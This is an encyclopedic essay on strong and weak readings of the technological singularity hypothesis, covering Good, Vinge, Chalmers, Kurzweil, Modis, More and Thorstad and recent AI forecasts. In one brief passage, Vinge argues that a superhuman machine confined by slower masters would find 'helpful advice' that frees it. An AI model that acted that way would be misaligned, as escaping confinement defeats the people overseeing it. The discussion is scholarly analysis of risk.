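# Strong and weak readings of the technological singularity hypothesis

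## What the hypothesis claims, and what "strong" and "weak" have meant

The technological singularity hypothesis is the claim that advancing technology, chiefly machine intelligence, will bring a break in human history. In the usual version, researchers build machines about as intelligent as people, those machines help to build more intelligent ones, and progress soon becomes too fast for anyone to foresee or steer. People who take the idea seriously disagree about how much would change. Some expect intelligence, or human life, to pass beyond its present limits altogether, while others expect a large but limited transformation with serious risks and benefits. The labels "strong" and "weak" suit this disagreement, but writers have also used them for several others.

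The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, such as the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. Von Neumann spoke of technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

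Recent definitions tie the singularity to artificial intelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI systems that reach the human level and can then develop systems above it, which quickly improve themselves or build still better ones. It defines the singularity as this sharp turn, after which AI development escapes human control and becomes hard to predict. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, gives a more demanding version, in which artificial agents improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate and soon exceed their makers by orders of magnitude. In this literature, superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more.

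### Good's argument and Vinge's answer

The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The reasoning has five steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
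2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines that are better still.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

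Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That date has passed, but none of the five steps depends on it. Step 5's condition that the machine be docile is a bigger difficulty, because steps 1 to 4 concern what the machine could do and give no reason to expect docility.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had recognized the runaway but had not pursued its worst consequences. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would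 no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge doubted that people could keep such a machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the captives would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also doubted that a legal ban would work. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, he argued, so a government that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. This argument from competition does not depend on any particular design for the machine.

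Vinge listed four routes to a superhuman mind, which did not have to be a computer: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He also described what would happen if all four failed. Hardware would stop improving some time in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines. People would have very powerful equipment but no way to improve it further, in what would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress. Vinge declined to call this a singularity, though it would be a large change by most standards, because he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of a singularity.

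### Chalmers's three senses

Chalmers (2010) wrote *The Singularity* partly to bring the argument to the attention of philosophers, who had mostly ignored it. He quotes Good's famous passage but stops just before the condition about docility. At that stage he is asking whether the explosion would happen at all, and he rebuilds the argument so that a critic can see exactly what to deny.

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; AI will soon lead to AI+; and AI+ will soon lead to AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the claim is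 more cautious than Vinge's. Chalmers also makes an exception for what he calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research, which would stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others.

A critic who grants that machines will one day match people can still reject the third premise. A machine slightly better than people at design might produce a successor only slightly better than itself, and each improvement might be smaller than the last. A critic can also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity by which mice, people and machines can be ranked. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that it is, but acknowledges that others could dispute this.

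He then separates three senses of the word. In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which he considers the core one and uses, it is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity. In the very strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

An example that Chalmers takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how the strict sense could arise on paper. Suppose that designers need two years of working time to double the speed of a computer, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

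2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and if each new generation is also somewhat more intelligent than the last, intelligence goes to infinity by the same date. Mathematicians call growth that reaches infinity at a definite moment a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth, by contrast, has a constant doubling time, so the quantity becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

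Chalmers concedes that no physical process can double without end. But he argues that physical limits probably lie far above the human brain's capacity, so speed and intelligence might still go far past human levels in a short time before reaching those limits. Others also use "singularity" without requiring infinite growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that only hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, produces an actual singularity, but that people use the word for any rapid take-off in AI capabilities.

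### Machines or amplified people

Chalmers's senses differ over the pace and shape of the change but leave open who or what becomes superintelligent. Eden (2016) bases his main distinction on that question in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report to policy makers from the Sapience Project, a London think tank. He finds that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines the same three things: acceleration in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output; a discontinuity, or turning point in human history; and superintelligence. He traces the metaphor to black holes rather than to mathematics. Nobody before superintelligence can foresee what follows it, just as nobody outside a black hole can observe what happens past its event horizon. On this account, the discontinuity is mostly that our measures and predictions lose their meaning,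 and Chalmers's strict sense matters less.

The three features fit two very different scenarios. In one, the superintelligence is software. Writers tend to present this scenario as a dystopia, with AI among the greatest threats to human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging their biology with technology, a process called intelligence amplification. It belongs to the wider field of enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities above their normal range. Writers who describe this scenario are usually hopeful, and imagine posthumans who overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on people who mix up the two scenarios and so use one word for both the worst and the best thing that could happen to humanity.

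The division is more useful for sorting hopes and fears than for sorting authors. Vinge included both stories in his list of routes, thought that amplification was very likely the easier of the two, and expected work on each to help the other.

### The pairs in use

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity. There is also no standard distinction between a strong and a weak version, and writers who use these terms have usually given their own definitions.

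Vinge also used "weak" and "strong", but he applied them to minds. A "weakly superhuman" mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs much faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind, though he found it hard to describe how. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the economist Kendiukhov (2020) needed a definition he could put into an equation. He defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong definition because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence or where to set the human level, and a quantity that goes to infinity passes every level. He acknowledges that this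 cannot happen, and treats the infinity as an idealisation that indicates an abrupt change of regime.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) use "strong" and "weak" for two claims about how fast AI capabilities will grow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They defend both, but consider the weak one much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar distinction, without those labels, between explosive growth and growth that is important but not explosive.

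Fisher and Severini use "strong" and "weak" to describe how confident someone is. They call people who believe that continued AI development will profoundly change society "transformationalists", and those who doubt it "skeptics". A strong transformationalist thinks the change is inevitable, and a weak one thinks it is likely. They classify Vinge as strong because he thought technological acceleration, an intelligence explosion and human competitiveness were enough to guarantee the outcome. They also classify Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, as strong. Their example of a weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that the arrival of "posthumanity" depended on present trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. Bostrom considered both conditions probable but neither certain. He envisioned a future about as radical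 as Vinge's, so "weak" here means only that he was less sure of it.

| Pair | Strong | Weak | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two readings | Intelligence or human life passes beyond present human limits altogether | The change is large but limited, with serious risks and benefits | How far the change goes |
| Vinge | A mind better in kind than a human one | A human-equivalent mind that runs much faster | The quality of the mind |
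| Kendiukhov | Machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time | Machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence | The mathematical threshold |
| Kirk-Giannini and Davidson | The more demanding claim about growth in AI capabilities | The less demanding claim about the same growth | The pace of growth |
| Fisher and Severini | A transformation of society is inevitable | A transformation of society is likely | The confidence of the forecast |

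The same scenario can be weak under one of these pairs of definitions and strong under another. If AI systems reached the human level and some agreed measure of their ability then doubled every year, after ten years it would be about a thousand times the human level. This growth is exponential, so it never reaches infinity, and Kendiukhov would call it a weak singularity however long it continued. Yet machines that capable might well find out how to halt ageing or rebuild the human mind. Expecting them to do so means expecting human life to pass beyond its present limits, which is the strong reading in the first row of the table. The transhumanist philosopher Max More uses the word "surge" for a historically fast passage to a posthuman condition in which nothing is infinite or instantaneous.

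From here on, "strong reading" and "weak reading" have the meanings given in that first row, which concern what would happen to people. A cure for most cancers or a few decades of very fast economic growth would fit the weak reading, whereas human minds running on computers, or lives with no natural end, would need the strong one. The boundary is not sharp, and a long enough series of limited changes could cross it. The strong reading is not defined by infinite growth, which physics rules out, because that would make it false from the start. Nor is it defined by confidence, since two people who foresee the same future would then hold different readings if one were more certain than the other. "Strong hypothesis" and "weak hypothesis" refer only to the claims that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson make about growth.

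### Three practical concerns

The choice of reading affects some present worries about AI more than others. It makes the least difference to environmental harm. Data centres use electricity and land while their owners are still finding out what the machines can do, so they affect the neighbours whichever reading proves right. The choice can still influence how much harm people will accept. Someone who expects AI to end disease may accept a level of pollution that someone who expects better software would not.

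The readings differ more sharply over access to enhancement. If enhancement improves memory or health only by a limited amount, unequal access is a serious but familiar problem, like unequal access to medicine or schooling, and governments have some idea how to address it. Under the strong reading, the people who get enhancement first might surpass everyone else by as much as Good's machines would surpass humanity, and it is hard to see who could then close the gap.

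Machines could harm people under either reading. Eden reports that nearly all serious accounts describe the danger as indifference, in which a system does harm because its goal takes no account of people, and reject the film plot in which machines come to hate humanity. Such a system need not be superintelligent. An AI agent, which pursues a task through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code terminal, can do damage at a level of ability well within the weak reading. The strong reading also includes Vinge's worry that past a certain point no confinement would hold.

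## Kurzweil's strong reading: humans transcend biology

Ray Kurzweil has made the fullest case for the strong reading. He is an American inventor whose early work included software that could read print in any typeface and a machine that read aloud to blind people. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps his two best-known dates, 2029 for AI to reach the human level and 2045 for the Singularity. He expects people to merge with machines rather than be overtaken by them.

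### The limits that would fall

Kurzweil has a low opinion of the current human body and brain. The brain runs about a hundred trillion connections at once, which makes it good at spotting patterns, but its basic operations are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. The body, which he calls version 1.0, fails in countless ways and needs constant upkeep.

Kurzweil expects genetics to deal with much disease and ageing, and nanotechnology with the rest. Doctors would switch off harmful genes, for instance by RNA interference, and later use nanobots (microscopic robots) to repair tissue and remove disease at the level of molecules. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, a critical review of the second book, reports that Kurzweil treats death as a technical problem close to a solution. Kurzweil expects diligent people to reach "longevity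 escape velocity" by around 2030, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. He says that people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever.

Merging with computers would speed up and expand human thought. Nanobots in the brain would connect it to outside computing power, and by the end of this century the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided brain. In a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil described nanobots that would also block signals from the real senses and replace them with simulated ones, so that the brain would feel as if it were in a virtual world.

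The most radical step is to leave the biological brain altogether. Kurzweil thinks that a person is a pattern of information, because the particles in a body change within weeks while the pattern continues. If he is right, a computer could run the pattern just as well. In the 2024 book he compares this to a picture file, which looks the same whether it is on a floppy disk or a USB drive. He raised a difficulty himself in an essay on personal identity. A good enough scan would produce a copy that shared his pattern and could pass for him, but the original could still be alive and mortal, so copying would not obviously save anyone from death. Kurzweil expects most people to change over gradually, as implants take on more of the brain's work. This avoids creating two people who could claim the same identity, but it doesn't prove that the person at the end is the one who started.

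He also expects nanotechnology to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, and he answers worries about energy and unequal access by pointing to the resulting wealth. After the merger, intelligence would spread from Earth and reorganise the matter of the universe for computing. He concedes that the Singularity will also increase people's power to act on their destructive inclinations.

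### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's argument begins with what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolution, including the evolution of technology, speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. His short statement of the law in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) uses computers as the example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers designed new computers on existing ones, which worked out many of the details, and automated factories built the new machines.

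Kurzweil applies the law to all of history, which he divides into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch. He supports the pattern with a chart of major events. The gaps between events shrink from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

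The law applies to a succession of technologies, which Kurzweil claims keeps growing exponentially even as each technology levels off. A single technology typically follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a plateau. Vacuum tubes, for example, stopped getting faster, and transistors replaced them. Kurzweil finds that computing power has grown faster than an ordinary exponential, with its doubling time falling from three years in the early twentieth century to two in the middle and about one by 2002.

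He also estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. By his reckoning the whole twentieth century achieved only about twenty years' worth of progress at the speed of the year 2000. The twenty-first would achieve on the order of twenty thousand years' worth. The figure comes out if one credits every decade with the speed reached at its end:

20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years.

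Kurzweil's arithmetic is fine, but there is no agreed way to count years of progress in general, as there is to count transistors or calculations per dollar. His claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade is therefore much weaker than his claim about computers.

### From computing power to a date

The dates rest mostly on hardware. Kurzweil set out his estimate of the brain's capacity when More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, compared their expectations. He starts with 100 billion neurons (10^11), gives each an average of 1,000 connections, and assumes that each connection performs 200 calculations a second:

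10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second.

He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about 2023 and one cent to buy it in about 2037. Multiplying by ten billion people gives 2 × 10^26 for the human race, which he expected $1,000 to buy in about 2049.

Each of the three inputs is rough, but Kurzweil points out that large errors move the dates only a little. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is a thousand times too low delays the result by about ten years. This defence works only while the doubling continues, and it assumes that counting operations is the right way to measure what a brain does.

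*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by the research group AI Impacts on the 2005 book, reconstructs how Kurzweil gets from there to 2045. The book uses slightly different figures, including about 10^16 calculations a second for one brain.

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations a second.
2. The world will then spend about $10^12 a year on computing, so each year's new hardware will perform about 10^26 calculations a second.
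3. That is roughly the capacity of all living human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second, and each year's new hardware will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.
5. The change in the early 2030s is not yet deep enough to count as the Singularity, but the change in the mid-2040s is.

AI Impacts found a slip in this argument. Comparing all the world's machine computation with all human thinking requires the total stock of working computers, but Kurzweil uses the hardware produced in one year. The group thinks the two numbers are probably similar in practice, and a quick calculation supports this. If production doubles every year, all earlier years together add up to about one more year's production (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). The true stock is then at most twice Kurzweil's figure, and a factor of two corresponds to a year or less of growth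 in his scenario.

Step 5 is the weaker point. AI Impacts sees no reason why a billion should be the threshold, or why machines equal to the whole human race would not cause a profound disruption ten years earlier. Kurzweil's reply to More partly answers this. He wrote that a machine that passed for human in 2029 would not immediately alter human identity, and that biotechnology, nanotechnology and the rest would need longer to mature. But then the date depends on how fast those fields mature, which the billion figure does not measure.

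### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil agrees that intelligence requires suitable software as well as fast hardware, and he proposed to get that software from the brain. Researchers would scan the brain in ever finer detail, build mathematical models of its neurons and regions, and combine the models. By 2002, he said, they had modelled at least two dozen of its several hundred regions. Scanning resolution and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year, so he expected a complete enough model by 2029. He also thought the task was smaller than it looks, because the human genome compresses to about 23 million bytes and only about half of that specifies the brain's initial structure.

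The last argument proves less than it seems to, because the genome contains instructions for growing a brain inside a body, and most of what an adult knows comes later, from experience. The yearly doubling doesn't show that understanding is growing at the same rate either, since a database can double in size while the people who study it understand little more than before. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar point. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises his article, in which he argues that human-level AI needs either a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate one, or an equivalent built from scratch. Allen thought the understanding would not come by 2045 without a massive acceleration in science.

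AI companies took the third path. They trained large networks on text, images and other data, without a region-by-region model of the brain. Kurzweil had allowed for this, telling More that copying the brain was only one way to succeed and served to show that some way existed. If AI reaches the human level by 2029, his date will have been right even though he was largely wrong about the method.

### Objections to extending the curve

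The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis collected much of the data behind Kurzweil's chart of major events and came to the opposite conclusion. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth always follows an S-curve in the end. The simplest S-curve is the logistic function, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come:

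X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

Here M is the final ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential, so someone living through that period can't easily tell the two apart. When the quantity reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher than the curve, and Modis thinks most people would notice the difference.

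Kurzweil often says that technology is reaching the "knee" of its curve, where growth becomes explosive. Modis objects that an exponential has no knee. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the apparent bend moves when one rescales the vertical axis. He therefore defines the knee as the time when growth begins to affect society seriously. He places it in the early 1930s for American oil production, at 7% of the ceiling, and in about 1850 for world population, at 8%. From such cases he infers that growth after the knee is limited to a factor of about 7 to 14, far less than the factor of billions that Kurzweil needs.

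According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that his curves will eventually flatten, but says they will do so after the Singularity. Kurzweil also says that new S-curves will replace the old ones. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves forms a larger one, which flattens too. Both men therefore expect growth to level off, but they disagree about how high it will get first.

Modis's estimate of that height fits poorly with his own example of computing. He reports that the number of transistors on an Intel processor doubled every two years from the early 1970s, which means about eleven doublings, or two-thousandfold growth, between 1990 and 2012. If computers were already seriously affecting society in 1990, the limit of 14 is too low. His case is stronger for the American economy, which Kurzweil treats as exponential. A logistic curve fit the data about three times better than an exponential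 one, as measured by the chi-squared statistic.

Modis also fitted both kinds of curve to the list of major events. The logistic curve predicted the next milestone in 2033. The exponential curve predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year after that. This acceleration did not happen, but if the AI systems of the 2020s count as a milestone, the logistic curve's prediction was about a decade late. Modis suspects that the whole pattern could be an illusion, because people remember more events from the recent past than from the distant past.

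The historian Michael Bess tried to show that Kurzweil's extrapolation leads to absurdity. Kurzweil had written that the world would make another twenty years' worth of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same again in the next seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix to one of his books, Bess kept halving the interval, to 3.5 years, then 1.75, and so on. After fifteen rounds, about 27 years on, all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into eight hours. Bess argued that real exponential processes exhaust themselves before reaching such extremes, as a nuclear chain reaction stops when its fuel runs out or blows apart.

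Bess added the halving. Kurzweil explicitly assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which makes the later intervals shrink more slowly. If the doubling is smooth, the first twenty years' worth of progress takes about 12.5 years, the second 6.6, the third 4.5, the fourth 3.4 and the fifteenth about eleven months. A century's worth of change in eleven months would still be extraordinary, but not absurd like eight hours, and the series never reaches infinity.

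Kurzweil has rejected a similar extension of his chart of major events. The journalist Kevin Drum had continued its line to the present day, and Kurzweil, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the result "utterly invalid". Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, and the horizontal one shows years before the present. A straight line on such a chart means that the gap between events is always the same fraction of the time left until "the present", so infinitely many events fall just before the day the chart was drawn, whatever day that is. Kurzweil is right that nobody should extend the line, but this also means that the chart can't help date the Singularity, so 2045 depends on the figures for hardware.

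### Max More's surge

Max More is a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to go beyond human limits. He shared Kurzweil's hopes but trusted the curves less. In their dialogue, he distinguished three meanings of the Singularity.

- The wall is a limit on prediction, like the event horizon in Eden's account. Some people attach a date to it, such as 2035, while others think that the horizon moves further off as people advance.
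- The AI-singularity, which More associates with the roboticist Hans Moravec, begins when superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI. The machines leave people behind, unless they are kind enough to raise them to their own level by uploading their minds.
- The surge is More's fast but finite passage to a posthuman condition.

More expected the third, a surge, which is gentler than the others because it comes in stages, and different people can be at different stages at the same time. He thought it fairly likely that people would achieve very long lives before superintelligence. But the outcome is as radical as anything in Kurzweil. More's posthumans don't age, have superhuman intelligence and can reshape their own bodies and emotions, and people today would find their lives largely incomprehensible. Slower change gives people time to notice mistakes and change course, but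 the outcome still belongs to the strong reading, because someone who stops ageing after fifty years of gradual treatment has passed the same limit as someone who stops overnight.

Kurzweil accepted the surge. He said that his laws implied at least that much, and that growth would stay finite even if it looked vertical to unenhanced people. The equations he worked out with Moravec need only a small change to produce infinite growth.

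Kurzweil and Max More disagreed over whether the surge was inevitable. More considered it very likely, but he thought a biological weapon might destroy humanity or a culture might turn against change. Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the long trends, and that legal or religious obstacles were like stones in a stream. More accepted that a worldwide halt was improbable, but he pointed out that a local, temporary one could still kill people waiting for a treatment.

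More also pointed to the delay between inventing something and using it well. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s, when they finally reorganised their work around the machines. As a consultant, he had watched firms buy good software and fail with it because they didn't change their procedures and incentives. He concluded that the slower parts of society would hold back the faster ones, by a couple of years or perhaps by twenty. Kurzweil answered that people were adopting new technologies faster than before, that firms which couldn't change would lose to firms which could, and that farmers who plough with oxen had not slowed down Intel.

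The Intel example shows that invention can continue while most people make no use of it. It doesn't answer More's point, because the strong reading is about human lives, and a treatment for ageing changes no lives if it stays in the laboratory. More and Kurzweil ended up with similar dates. More's best guess was the middle of the century, within a range from 2020 to 2100, and Kurzweil put the gap between them at about five years.

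### Salvation

More's greater worry was the attitude of some believers. He feared that people would treat the Singularity like the salvation many religions promise, as a "Future Rapture" that would rescue them suddenly, on a known date and through the work of others. He called such people Passive Singularitarians. He already knew advocates of very long life who neither exercised nor ate well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died.

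Kurzweil disliked the passivity too, but suggested that the human longing for salvation might exist to anticipate the Singularity. More asked who could have given people such an inclination. Kurzweil called it a useful survival tool for a species that can extend its own abilities. That answer doesn't explain how evolution, which has no foresight, could prepare people for a particular future event. More's simpler explanation was that people who feel helpless before a problem like to believe in a higher power that can solve it.

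Zimmerman (2008), in *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?*, connects Kurzweil's ideas with theosis, the Christian teaching that human beings can become godlike. St Paul hoped for a redeemed body in a redeemed creation, and Kurzweil likewise expects an end to mortal flesh followed by the awakening of the whole universe. But Christians receive this transformation through God's grace, while Kurzweil's posthumans achieve it by engineering. Fisher and Severini observe that Kurzweil turned a reflection on computer hardware into a purpose built into the universe. They also recall that he replied "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

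A resemblance to religion doesn't make a forecast false. A better objection, from Bess, is that nobody can stand outside history to check whether it has a destination. He adds that Kurzweil lacks a sense of the tragic. The superpowers came close to nuclear war in October 1962, and a civilisation that can destroy itself has no guaranteed future. Bess's first point applies to Kurzweil's sixth epoch, which no one alive could test, but not to his dated predictions.

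### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil's record on computers is mixed. He predicted in *Accelerating Intelligence* that by 2009 computers would disappear, glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, and people would have fast wireless internet at all times. He was roughly right about the internet, but most people still look at a screen. His forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain in 2023 was too early by his own measure. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card of the time, cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 8 × 10^13 standard calculations a second, several hundred times too few per dollar. The less precise arithmetic that AI programs use narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

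The forecast for 2029 has held up much better, and many people who once thought it wild now think it early or about right. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) gave the same model 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions on interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely. Research is harder to automate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

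Forecasters disagree about when general AI will arrive. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) found a median forecast of 2050 among experts, using a demanding definition of such AI and assuming that it arrives this century.

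Kurzweil's predictions about bodies have done worse. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, said that in fifty years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said it would take five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking a gene that controls fat storage. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss only in 2021, and it works mainly by reducing appetite. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil expected society to feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020, but regulators did not approve the first medicine based on CRISPR, a precise method of gene editing, until late 2023. He also predicted that the 2020s would bring machines that make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and nobody has built one.

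Kurzweil doesn't expect longevity escape velocity until about 2030. No treatment in general use stops human ageing. Sarosiek objects that ageing involves more than damaged molecules, because genes, environment and the body's regulation all interact. Kurzweil answers that AI will speed up the biology, so the AI progress he forecast could still make his other predictions come true. AI may well find promising treatments quickly, but to know that one of them adds twenty years to human life, researchers have to wait for people to live those years or find a reliable early sign of slower ageing.

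## The philosophers' dispute: Thorstad's objections and a weaker hypothesis in reply

Kurzweil derives his dates from trends in computer hardware. Chalmers thinks such trends are a poor guide because the biggest obstacle to AI is software, and he argues instead from the loop Good described. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Neither guess is part of his argument, which allows centuries for reaching that level. His critic Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of discussion that machines may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the claim that their intelligence would then grow explosively.

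### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers gives two arguments that people will build human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and if engineers could simulate its workings closely enough, the simulation would behave roughly as the brain does, which would make it AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same thing much faster.

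The physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computation can reproduce. Chalmers answers that an artificial system could use those processes too. The philosopher John Searle objects that even a complete simulation of a brain might understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that acts like a superintelligence will change the world whether or not it is conscious. He admits that the argument from evolution has a gap, because human intelligence may have needed a very complicated history or a lot of luck.

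The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible since, as he notes, better sex would not produce more intelligent children. A more exact copy of a brain would not be more intelligent than the original either. Writing programs and learning algorithms is extendible, because programmers nearly always find something to improve. The leading AI systems of the 2020s come from machine learning, so the premise that AI will lead to AI+ looks safer now than it did in 2010.

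The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. Suppose that every machine can design a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio. If the ratio is 10%, the number of generations n needed to reach a hundred times the starting level is given by

1.1^n = 100, so n ≈ 48.3.

The forty-ninth generation would pass that level. Chalmers expects the steps to be quick because AI+ machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

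### The proportionality thesis

Most of the weight falls on the words "at least the same ratio". Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis: when designers become more intelligent, their ability to design intelligent systems increases at least in proportion. He also describes what would happen if it failed. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would go on improving forever without getting far:

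1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

No machine in this series is more than about 21% more intelligent than the one that started it.

In support of the thesis, Chalmers suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest years of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would stay high through dozens of generations. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and didn't design computers. It also isn't obvious, on Thorstad's view, that the difference between Turing and everyone else was small.

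Thorstad is right about the example, but Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Chalmers adds that a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers also shows how to run the argument without assuming that intelligence is one measurable thing. Any ability that helps its owner build systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, could explode by itself. The importance of such an explosion depends on what else improves with it. Better programmers may also be better scientists, but they need not be wiser or happier, and Chalmers leaves open how closely such abilities are correlated. This matters for Kurzweil's hopes because a machine could become extraordinarily good at writing software without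 discovering how to stop people ageing.

### Defeaters

Chalmers applies his exception for defeaters to all three premises. The exception covers only what stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. If it covered everything that might prevent a singularity, the argument would amount to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

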